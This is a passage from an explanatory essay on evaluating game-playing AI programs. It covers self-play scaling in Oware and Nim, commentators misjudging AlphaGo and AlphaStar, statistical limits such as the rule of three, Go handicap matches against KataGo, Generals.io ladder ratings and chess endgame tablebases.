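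To test whether the frequencies of positions affect how much a larger network helps, Neumann and Gros changed those frequencies by changing how randomly the finished programs chose their moves. The benefit of network size changed too, even at settings where the randomness did not make the programs' moves worse. This supports a causal link, though Neumann and Gros say they still have no complete theory that leads from position frequencies to Elo ratings.

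In checkers and in Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings at first rose with network size but then fell. Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached the limit set by perfect play.

In both games, captures gradually empty the board, so many different games end in the same few positions, and these become some of the most frequent in the training data. The larger Oware networks evaluated such endings better than the smaller ones did, but they evaluated openings worse. The loss matters more than the gain, because a search can solve most endings without the network, while good opening play depends on it. During training, the largest network's errors on early positions first shrank and then grew.

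Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because an ending has a fixed result, whereas the expected result of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, so the network forgets what it learned about openings. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because leaving all the late positions out of training did not solve the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. Still, Oware shows that a program can unlearn something important during self-play, which is a problem for Silver's view that more training tends to remove errors.

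### Nim and a rule that networks struggle to learn

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule for perfect play has been known since 1901. Write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
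| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column has an even count, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even. Here only the twos column is odd, and the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. Any reply changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make the counts even again. If the opponent takes the whole heap of 5, for example, the first player reduces the 4 to 1, leaving two single counters. The opponent takes one and the first player takes the last. Programmers call this column-by-column test for odd counts "exclusive or".

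Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, as Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announced in March. The heaps start with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on, so the five-heap game starts with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Because the rule gives the right answer for any position, Zhou and Riis could check the network directly instead of relying on match results:

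| Heaps | Possible positions | Value estimates that name the right winner | Network's first choice of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | modestly better than random |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, as by guessing | about the same as random |

The program's rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and much more slowly with six. With seven, it rose until about the 420th round of training and then largely stopped. So for hundreds of rounds the program got better at beating its earlier versions, even though its network barely distinguished good moves from bad ones.

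Search didn't make up for this. From the seven-heap starting position, the network gave all moves nearly equal probability and valued the resulting positions near zero. After more than four million simulated lines of play, the search still had no preference for a winning move. (There are three: taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. Zhou and Riis list the first as taking 7, which the rule shows to be a mistake.)

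Parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, is hard for a network to learn because partial information is useless. A chess program that overlooks one pawn can still judge most positions fairly well, but in Nim, if one heap is hidden, the others give almost no indication of who is winning. A network that learns by small corrections therefore gains little from being nearly right. Early self-play makes this worse because weak players lose many positions they should have won, and the network learns from these wrong results.

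Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap game. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stores each position separately. After the same training, the table's move choices were about twice as accurate as the network's, so the training procedure can work. The table's value estimates were no better than the network's, however, so this control mainly shows a problem with choosing moves. In the other control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The network learned to play this version well within ten rounds, but the best strategy is to take one counter at a time, so the game is easier than Nim in other ways besides not involving parity.

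Lack of practice may also explain part of the failure with seven heaps. Training seems to have consisted of 500 rounds of 100 games each. If so, and using the length of random games (about 10 moves with five heaps and 16 with seven), each possible position came up about 130 times on average with five heaps but little more than once with seven. A program that had learned the rule wouldn't need practice on every position, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more training would have helped.

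The failure also depends on the network's input. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an interactive page about Riis's later work, compares a network given only the current heaps with one also given the previous position. Only the network given both positions learns, while the other stays near chance. If the columns were even before the opponent moved, the change to one heap shows which columns are now odd, so the network needn't work through all the heaps. The failure therefore comes from this combination of network, input and training, and a different design may avoid it.

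### Other ways for progress to stop

Another cause is that self-play seldom reaches some positions, which leaves gaps in what even the successful five-heap program learns. The program gives 97.9% probability to the winning first move, taking the whole heap of nine, so it rarely encounters the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, in which that heap remains and someone has taken two counters from the heap of seven. The only winning move there is to take seven counters from the nine, but the network gives 97.4% probability to taking eight. The percentages that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. Because the search follows the network's suggestions, it is weakest where the network gives a high probability to a wrong move.

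A design choice can also reduce a program's practice. In an earlier version of his chess program, Braun left the ends of long games out of the training data and searched them less deeply to save computation. The program then often failed to win from winning positions before the game reached its length limit. At the worst point, about 30% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of the training positions took their target from a shallow search of an unfinished game. These unreliable targets made the program even worse at finishing games, which led to more unfinished games. The program recovered after Braun restored the endings, but he changed several other settings at about the same time, so the recovery doesn't show how much each change mattered.

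A program can also stop improving because it cycles between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The StarCraft program AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents partly to avoid this. The "cyclic" attacks on Go programs are unrelated and are named after rings of stones. Jones also checked his best programs against perfect play, which guarded against mistaking a cycle for progress, and Neumann and Gros did the same in Connect Four. A rating based only on a program's own earlier versions, like the one in the Nim experiment, lacks this safeguard.

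The last cause is that the signal weakens when most games are drawn. Suppose a better way of playing some position raises the share of decisive games a program wins from 50% to 60%. If no games are drawn, 1,000 games should give 600 wins and 400 losses. That is a difference of 200, compared with the 32 or so that chance alone typically produces. If 90% are drawn, the same number of games should give 60 wins and 40 losses, a difference of 20, compared with about 10 from chance. With that many draws, it takes about ten times as many games to get equally clear evidence that the change was good.

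Draws become more common as chess programs get stronger. In Braun's matches against Stockfish, they rose from less than a quarter of games played without search to 56% of games in the strongest pairing. It is less clear whether draws ever halt training. A program like AlphaZero also learns from which moves its search preferred, which it can do even when a game is drawn. Hex and Nim can't end in a draw, so the studies of those games provide no evidence on whether draws halt training.

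### What a rising curve at human level predicts

The straight-line stretches of these curves have no term for human skill, so there is no reason to expect them to bend at human level. Suppose a program has just matched the best human, its rating has been rising steadily with compute, and it is still far from perfect play. With ten times the compute and a suitably larger network, it should score about 78% against that human on the Connect Four slope and 95% on the Hex slope, assuming that gains against other programs carry over to people. Tests give some support for forecasting across a tenfold increase in compute, and Zheng and colleagues had some success across a hundredfold increase.

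The forecast fails for games that people can already play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, or Nim for anyone who knows the rule, because no program can surpass them. For chess, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that programs may be able to keep improving as compute grows by many more factors of ten. It adds that strength may have no upper limit in some games without draws. That can't be true of all such games, since Jones's programs reached the limit in Hex, which has no draws.

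One program's curve is also a poor guide to a program with a different design, as the two Stratego programs show. Results on a small version of a game don't always carry over to a larger one either. They did in Hex, but in Nim the five-heap results alone would have suggested much better play at seven heaps than the program achieved, though the slowdown at six heaps suggested they might not carry over. Testing several sizes is therefore more informative than testing one size thoroughly.

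A rising rating doesn't show that a program plays well in every position. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position. They imagine a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. After that, every move takes one counter, and the opponent is the first to run out of moves. A program that has memorised this first move will win whenever it goes first, so matches from that position can't show whether it can tell an odd number of heaps from an even one.

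## What can be learned by watching a program's mistakes?

A program can win every match from the starting position and still play badly from other positions, as the Nim example shows. Good players can look for such flaws by watching its games and pointing out the bad moves. But they may call a good move a mistake because they don't understand it, or miss a weakness because it never comes up in the games they watch.

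### Good moves that look bad

In the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a stone in open space on the fifth line. Hurley (2025) reports in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that the announcers and many of the Go players in the room thought it looked like a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that one human player in 10,000 would have chosen it. The stone later became a connecting point that decided the game. Silver told MIT Technology Review that the move had surprised the program's makers too.

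AlphaGo also gave away points late in games that it was winning. A human who is ahead likes to keep a large lead in case of later errors. AlphaGo's reward depended only on who won, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by fifty. Suppose one move leads to a 1-point win 90% of the time and a 1-point loss otherwise, while another leads to a 10-point win 80% of the time and a 10-point loss otherwise. The average margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points for the first move and 8 − 2 = 6 points for the second. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the first, which looks like a loss of about five points to a commentator who counts territory.

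Irpan, a researcher who wrote up each game during the match, considered two explanations for moves that gave up points. Either the search had failed to detect that the move lowered the chance of winning, or it had found that giving up the points made the rest of the game more certain. He thought the second was more likely if the program went on to win, especially for moves near the end of the game, where programs with AlphaGo's type of search are strongest. But a win is weak evidence for the second explanation, since a program that is far ahead can make real mistakes and still win.

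While the third game was in progress, Yudkowsky argued more generally that if you think X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that X is worse than you thought or Y is better. He compared finding AlphaGo's mistakes to finding an exploitable pattern in stock prices by eye. Prices are often wrong in hindsight, and AlphaGo didn't play perfectly either, but to say in advance whether a price is too high or too low, you need information that the price doesn't already reflect. He suspected that the professionals who saw the first two games as even until late had misread the board. Lee's chances may have been shrinking all along through small errors that no human could see.

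The argument requires the program to judge the position in question better than the observer does, but not perfectly. A winning record only shows that it judges better on average. An observer can also be sure of some mistakes without being the stronger player. If a tic-tac-toe program fails to block two in a row, anyone can see that its opponent can win on the next move.

### The fourth game

AlphaGo had a strong lead in the fourth game when Lee, at move 78, wedged a stone between two of its stones. According to Irpan, AlphaGo's reply was wrong but not obviously so, and some professional commentators were considering it too. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning did not drop until around move 87. It then played a series of poor moves, including one that even Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go, could tell was awful. It made up part of the deficit but eventually resigned.

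At the press conference, a journalist said that experts had seen no sense in these moves by AlphaGo but had hesitated to call them mistakes, in case the moves had a purpose they had missed. Yudkowsky had recommended this kind of hesitation, but in this case the moves were mistakes.

Yudkowsky partly withdrew the argument in notes added to his post. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to understand but a few were actually stupid. He called the stage when people can still exploit such flaws the "Kasparov Window", after Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. He also conceded that AlphaGo's games might have looked close because of a quirk in its search method, not because it was playing subtly. He kept the original argument for chess, where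 he thought programs had passed the window years before. An observer therefore has to know that a program is past the window before using the argument, and watching its games is a poor way to find out.

Irpan thought the most likely explanation for the collapse was how AlphaGo's search behaves when it is losing. If every sensible move seems to lose, the search starts to prefer a wild move that wins if the opponent blunders. When the opponent answers correctly, the position gets worse, and the next wild move looks even better. He had seen the same thing in his own tic-tac-toe program. Faced with two threats, it blocked neither and made two in a row elsewhere, because it could win only if it got another turn. Every move in that position loses against perfect play, so by that standard the program's move wasn't a mistake. Some of AlphaGo's awful moves may have been harmless in the same sense,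 if its position was already lost.

He also expected that such explanations would never be more than reasonable theories, because each move came from millions of calculations by networks that nobody could interpret. Hurley reports that DeepMind's team cancelled a day of sightseeing to look for a bug and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, said that the "bug" was Lee's ingenious move.

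Observers who had trusted AlphaGo too much in the fourth game trusted it too little in the fifth, when commentators kept asking whether it was about to collapse again. It missed a well-known tactical sequence early on and fell behind in one corner, but it came back to win, and according to Irpan the only questionable moves came when it was ahead.

### How many flagged moves are errors?

The better a program plays, the less a commentator's criticism is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a program's moves are errors, and that a commentator catches half of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good moves. In 10,000 moves there are 100 errors, of which the commentator flags 50. There are also 9,900 good moves, of which the commentator flags 495. Only 50 of the 545 flagged moves, or about 9%, are real errors. The same commentator does much better with a club player who makes errors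 on 20% of moves:

| In 10,000 moves | Program | Club player |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 2,000 |
| Errors flagged | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good moves flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flagged moves that are errors | 9% | 71% |

If the program improves until only 0.1% of its moves are errors, the share falls to 1%, even though the commentator judges moves as well as before.

A second commentator helps only if their judgments are independent of the first's. If the two are equally skilled but make unrelated errors, both will flag 25 of the program's 100 errors and about 25 of its good moves, so half of the moves they both flag are errors. But professionals learn from the same teachers and books, and tend to find the same moves strange. If the second commentator always agrees with the first, the share of flagged moves that are errors stays at 9%. A database of solved endings never flags a good move,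 so every move it flags is an error. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a commentary on AlphaZero, suggests testing the program on positions where the perfect answers are known.

The example treats all flags alike, but a commentator may be nearly certain about a one-move blunder and only uneasy about an unusual plan. Yudkowsky's argument works best against doubts about unusual plans.

Silver has described a case where the critics seem to have been wrong. Buteau's *Lessons from David Silver* quotes his interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in which he says his team set up positions where the original AlphaGo had made mistakes. According to Silver, AlphaZero's solutions made a professional player reconsider what counted as a mistake, and the player eventually sided with the program against his fellow professionals.

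This is one player's judgement, reported by the person who led the work on the program, and AlphaZero's reputation may have partly persuaded the player. The evidence would be stronger if other players had tried AlphaZero's moves and won more games with them. Even so, the story points to a problem with any list of known errors, including the 100 misjudged positions Silver's team used to measure progress. If human experts decided which answers were right, a program that has become stronger than those experts can be marked wrong for choosing a better move.

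Go and chess players have been able to make that kind of check by copying the programs. Silver told Communications of the ACM that several books now explain how people should use AlphaGo's strategies. He also said that AlphaZero often sacrifices a lot of material for a long-term advantage, which can shock chess players, and that its games have encouraged them to be more flexible. Players who adopt a program's strategies when titles and prize money are at stake provide better evidence than commentators who praise them.

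### A thousand games without a failure

Watching a program win is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a program fails in a proportion p of its games, where a failure might be a loss or a particular kind of blunder. If the games are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n games is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

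(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 1,000 games without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 games without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, since the limit is about 3 divided by the number of games. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

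The approximation is inaccurate for short matches, but the exact formula still works. After AlphaGo's first three wins, it gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A player who wins 63% of games against AlphaGo would still lose three in a row about 5% of the time, so the score alone could not show that a loss like the one that followed was unlikely.

The limit also applies only to opponents like the ones already met. If ordinary opponents stumble on a program's weakness once in 100,000 games, a test of 1,000 games has about a 1% chance of revealing it, and an honest tester will report a failure rate below 0.3%. But an opponent who knows how to reach the weakness can win every game. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human in normal play, had a hidden weakness that trained opponents learned to exploit.

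Watching more games of the same kind doesn't reveal many new mistakes. If a program and its opponent both always make the same move in the same position, every game between them will be the same. Varying the opponents reveals more, particularly if they are looking for weaknesses in the program. Members of the public found ways to exploit OpenAI's Dota 2 program even after it had beaten top professionals.

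The choice of games also limits what an observer can learn. *Truth from Zero* criticizes DeepMind for having released only 10 of AlphaZero's 100 games against Stockfish, all of them hand-picked wins. Those ten games include two sacrifices that the commentary calls "ethereal", but they show almost nothing about how often AlphaZero made mistakes.

### AlphaStar's victories

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned first from human games and then from playing against a league of other versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). TLO was playing a faction he doesn't specialise in, while MaNa, a higher-ranked player,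 was using his usual faction.

Ten straight wins are compatible with a loss rate of up to 26%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. The wins were also a poor test for hidden weaknesses, because the professionals faced a different agent in each of the eleven games, counting one later exhibition game, and had little chance to learn any one agent's habits.

Critics said that AlphaStar had won by being faster than any human. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, and in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270. Its peak rate over five seconds was also lower, at 495 actions a minute to his 615. But Korzekwa found that MaNa reached his peak early in the game by flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise orders to individual units.

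Korzekwa then measured peak speeds in 15 games between professionals and found no player who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, and its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. AlphaStar also saw the whole visible map at once in these games, while a human has to move a camera. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he had to judge by eye which actions counted as combat and says he is no expert at the game.

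If he is right, AlphaStar could have won the ten games with mediocre planning, because perfect control of a battle can make up for a bad decision about when to fight it. The dispute also makes AlphaStar's later errors harder to interpret. When a program loses after its speed or view has been restricted, its decisions may be as good as before, but it may no longer be able to make up for the bad ones.

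MaNa won the exhibition game in January 2019, against a new agent that had to control a camera. He harassed its base in a way that made it mishandle its army, and kept exploiting the same failure. Korzekwa offers three explanations. Controlling the camera may have been too hard for the agent. The agent may also have needed more training. It had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and agents with that little training had lost to the later ones 94% of the time. Or all the agents may have had weaknesses like this, and MaNa needed a few games to find one. Korzekwa favours the first two explanations but says the third is hard to dismiss. Nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the earlier agents had ever faced MaNa's tactic in training.

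### What AlphaStar's blunders mean

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind let AlphaStar play anonymously on the public European server, with a camera view and stricter limits on how fast it could act. It reached the Grandmaster league, the top 200 players in a region, and DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players. By one count, it won about 55% of its games against other Grandmasters.

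Players who suspected they had faced AlphaStar published recordings of the games. Some of the oddities were harmless, such as the suspected accounts never using control groups, the keyboard shortcuts with which every strong human selects units. A program that sends its commands directly does not need them. But AlphaStar also hurt its own chances by walling itself into its base, crowding its units into dangerous bottlenecks and sticking with failing tactics. In one game, it trapped its new units behind its own factories. Its faction's factories can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one, then started to rebuild it before the units had got out.

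Critics argued online that more of the same training would not fix such errors. A human strategist can reject plan X by foreseeing that an opponent could respond with Y, but AlphaStar's league replaced agents that did X only after some opponent had learned to do Y. To explore as many strategies as humans do, this process might need more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

The critics' best evidence was how AlphaStar placed its buildings. One badly placed building does almost no harm, but a bad layout can lose the game, so trial and error gives little guidance on where each building should go. Networks have a similar problem with Nim, where a partly correct calculation doesn't help. AlphaStar tended to place supply depots at the entrance to its base and raise them to form a wall when attacked, which it probably learned from human games. But it left gaps in the wall, and raised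 the depots after the enemy had run past them.

The other side replied that planning is a computation like any other, and that a large enough network can learn it through training. The network in DeepMind's Go programs plays at a professional level without search, even in positions it has never seen. It is hard to say how this differs from strategic thinking, if training supposedly can't produce strategic thinking. StarCraft is more complicated than Go, so a program may need a larger network and more practice to play it equally well. The game with the trapped units also came from a version saved midway through training. That makes it weaker evidence about the finished program, though even a defender of AlphaStar suspected that the final version would make the same kind of mistake.

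Observers also made mistakes. One claimed that AlphaStar never scouted its opponent's buildings to see what was coming. He withdrew the claim after its developers showed games in which it did, though they agreed that it was weaker at scouting than at other things. AlphaStar also trained more workers than it could use efficiently, apparently as insurance against raids, and many fans wondered whether professionals should do the same. About two years and 1,000 games later, no player in the leading Korean league seems to have adopted extra workers as insurance. This suggests that the extra workers were a mistake, or at least that they don't help human players.

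Soon after DeepMind published its results, a newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. The critics were wrong that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players, but AlphaStar still made most of the errors they had listed. It left holes between its buildings that let enemy units in, and it was slow to build the right units against Serral's army. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to an early attack while his late-game army destroyed them. Two of its four wins were narrow. Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment, and under the same conditions a less famous player reportedly beat AlphaStar in seven games out of ten. The full title of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *How an algorithm became superhuman at Go*, about a talk by Silver in 2020, includes the words "but not StarCraft".

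These results fit both views, since a program that needs more training and one that can never learn to plan would probably both improve while still making a few stubborn errors. A direct test would be to train larger versions for longer by the same method and see whether the building errors disappear. Stratego provides some indirect evidence that more training and a larger network would help. Ataraxos beat a world champion at this game of hidden information, and its network was nearly as strong without any search. But Stratego players don't have to lay out bases or make hundreds of decisions a minute, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

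### Which errors are good evidence

A single odd move is weak evidence of a flaw, for the reasons behind the 9% in the example. If a program makes the same odd move whenever the position comes up, the move is a habit rather than an accident of one search. The habit may still be a good one, however. Some people admired AlphaStar's extra workers and others didn't, but the choice looked equally deliberate to both groups.

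An explanation makes a suspected error more convincing if it also predicts new cases. The claim that AlphaStar raises its depots only after an attack has begun, and leaves gaps between them, gives an opponent something specific to try in the next game. The broader claim that it "doesn't understand walls" predicts little. Irpan's account of game 4 similarly predicts that programs with this kind of search will play wildly when they are losing, as weaker Go programs and his tic-tac-toe program had already done.

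The best evidence is an error that an opponent can use to win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a player normally wins 10% of games against a program. After noticing a suspicious habit, the player tries to trigger it in 20 new games and wins 12. If the habit made no difference, the chance of winning 12 or more would be less than one in ten million. Counting wins doesn't require judging whether any particular move was bad, so the observer doesn't need to be stronger than the program.

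The 12 wins wouldn't change the program's results against everyone else, and it might still be the strongest player in the world in ordinary matches. They also wouldn't show whether more training would remove the weakness. OpenAI's Dota program lost one bad habit after further self-play but kept others that the public could exploit, and nobody could have told which habits would last by watching the games.

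## How can strength be measured when no human can win?

Once a program wins every even game against people, counting wins no longer measures how much stronger it is. Testers can instead have it play other programs or give its human opponents a head start.

### Ratings among programs

In a round robin, every program plays every other one, and a computer finds the ratings whose predicted scores under the Elo formula best fit all the results. Suppose A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C. Each score corresponds to a 200-point rating difference, so A should score 91% against C. If A scores only 80%, no set of ratings matches all three results, and the fitted ratings are a compromise.

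Ratings are least reliable when all the opponents are earlier versions of the same program. Suppose each new version wins 60% of its games against the one before, a lead of 70 rating points. After ten such steps the leads add up to 700 points, which predicts a score of 98% against the original. But if each version wins by exploiting a habit of its predecessor, the tenth may score barely higher than the original against other opponents.

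*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes a program that improved in this lopsided way. Straka's first program for Generals.io, an online game of territory and hidden armies, imitated human games and then played saved copies of itself. Whenever it beat the copy, the new version became the next opponent. It always settled on gathering an army and attacking. This took it from about 150th to about 100th on the public ladder, but people who knew how to defend could beat it. Straka then changed the reward and had the program play a small pool of opponents with different styles, and it reached the top 25. He thinks the new reward explains most of that gain.

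Playing outside opponents is a simple safeguard. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's Elo rating during training and also had it play 100-game matches against other programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. The Nim program of Zhou and Riis played only against its own earlier versions.

A program can be rated on the human scale only if some players have results against both humans and programs. Lopsided scores make the comparison imprecise. If a program wins 99 of 100 games against a group of humans, its lead could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,400 rating points (with 95% confidence), and chaining several such comparisons adds to the uncertainty. This is one reason Wang and colleagues got such different estimates for their copy of AlphaZero.

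### Two stones against KataGo

A handicap can make a one-sided match informative. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. The number of stones at which each side wins half the games measures the gap in strength between them.

In July 2026, KataGo gave two stones to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin had chosen the handicap himself. He said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would give him the advantage, according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Two stones are worth about 18 points, so KataGo had to gain more than that to win:

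| Game | Result | Points KataGo gained from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned when about 29 points behind | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | about 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | about 7 |

Shin therefore won the match 2–1. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) both left the handicap out of their headlines, though the Korea Times article explains it. Nothing in the match contradicts what Shin had said about even games, and KataGo gained points on him in all three. (The gains don't show by how much he would have lost an even game, because a player who is ahead gives up points for safety.)

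Two wins in three games are compatible with a winning chance anywhere from 9% to 99%. Shin's experience narrows this a little. According to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, before the match he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones. Afterwards he told The Korea Times that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently at that handicap. Two wins with two stones would have been very surprising if a top professional needed six, as some analysts had suggested might be the case. The best guess is a gap of two or three stones under the conditions of the match.

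Shin had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo would probably have played better with more time, so the gap applies only to KataGo at that setting.

Preparation affected the results too. In the second game, Shin steered into a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves and played it without an error. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it settled a quarter of the board, and every settled area left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. In the first game, KataGo's second move surprised him and made a month of preparation useless, though he thought it might have been a one-point mistake. A handicap match therefore measures how well someone can protect a lead against a particular program, which is a different skill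 from playing even games.

Human strength also changes, so it isn't a fixed standard for measuring programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from programs, humans would have found even a three-stone handicap difficult. The match also doesn't measure how far KataGo is from perfect play. A perfect player might be able to give KataGo handicap stones too, but nobody knows how many.

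### A program that people can still beat

Strength in Generals.io can be measured without a handicap because the best humans still win some of their games against programs. Straka reports that his second program, trained from scratch by self-play, won 199 games and lost 70 against the two highest-ranked humans. Its record was 172–58 against Mithraaaa and 27–12 against shimatetsu.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* also gives a later count, which runs to 20 September 2026 and includes all the accounts the two players used. The program's record is 189–67 against the first player and 32–18 against shimatetsu, which the Elo formula converts to leads of about 180 and 100 points. The first lead is secure, since the true win rate is above 68% with 95% confidence. The corresponding limit for shimatetsu is 51%, so that lead could be very small.

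The program played these humans directly in ordinary rated games, so the records need no chain of comparisons. They are also a fairly good test for weaknesses, because both players knew they were facing a program, it didn't change during its two-month main test, and Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a way to beat it. A player trying to win rating points still tests for weaknesses less thoroughly than an opponent trained only to exploit that one program.

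A 74% win rate is harder to interpret in this game. The map is random and most of it is hidden, so even a perfect player would lose sometimes, and 74% may be closer to the maximum than it would be in chess. Each turn also lasts only half a second, which is long enough for the program to make a considered move every time but may not be for a human. Speed could therefore account for part of the program's lead, as it probably did for AlphaStar. Testing a slower version of the game would help separate the effects of speed and judgement.

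The ladder rating adds less than it appears to. A running Elo rating changes after each game by

K × (actual score − expected score).

With K = 20, a player who was expected to score 0.76 gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games, which is about 40 for K = 10 and 10 for K = 40. When Straka and his colleagues recalculated the ladder from the same 173,776 games with different values of K, their program always came first, by 137 to 156 points. But the estimated chance that some other player would be rated at least as high was 0.3% for K = 10 and 25% for K = 40, because ratings are noisier when K is larger.

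The site displays a cautious rating: its estimate of a player's skill minus three times the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose the estimate stays at 100 while the uncertainty falls from 10 to 4 as the player completes more games. The displayed rating rises from 70 to 88, though the player hasn't improved. A program can also lose first place as others improve. Straka published his simulator and program, other people built on them, and by the time he wrote his account his program was second.

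### How to build a table of perfect answers

Ratings, handicaps and ladders compare players with each other. To measure how close a program is to perfect play, testers need to know the correct moves. For some positions, they can compute these by working backwards from the end of the game.

In one simple game, players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. Piles of one and two are wins for the player about to move, who can take everything. A pile of three is a loss, because both possible moves leave the opponent a winning pile. Four and five are wins, since the player can leave three, and six is a loss again. Each result follows from the results for smaller piles, so nobody has to look further ahead.

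An *endgame tablebase* applies this method to chess positions with few pieces:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, with each side to move, and marks the checkmates as lost for the player who is in check.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
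4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smallest tables first. They call this method retrograde analysis, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* explains. Tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The first seven-piece set took up more than a hundred terabytes. A free set followed, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Work on eight pieces is under way, according to Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases*.

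### Human errors in solved endings

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tables for up to six pieces to count human mistakes. They took about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. From these they collected every position with at most six pieces in which the player to move wasn't losing, which gave them 24.6 million positions from the amateurs and 880,000 from the top players. They called a move a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

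They chose this definition over a simpler one, which counts every move that a strong chess program rates lower than its own choice. Two moves can lead to the same result even though the program rates one higher, and then neither is a mistake. Players often judge their games the simpler way, which measures how closely they agree with the program.

Blunders became rarer as ratings rose, but the position mattered more than the player. Anderson and colleagues measured a position's danger by the share β of legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula fits the observed blunder rates well:

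blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any particular good move than any particular bad one. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If half the possible moves in a position are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. In the data, players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where nine in ten moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did where three in ten were. Stronger amateurs even got some common positions wrong more often than weaker amateurs did.

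An error rate is uninformative unless we know which positions it covers. A program that avoids complicated endings could have a lower error rate than a better program that seeks them out.

### Leela's errors in solved endings

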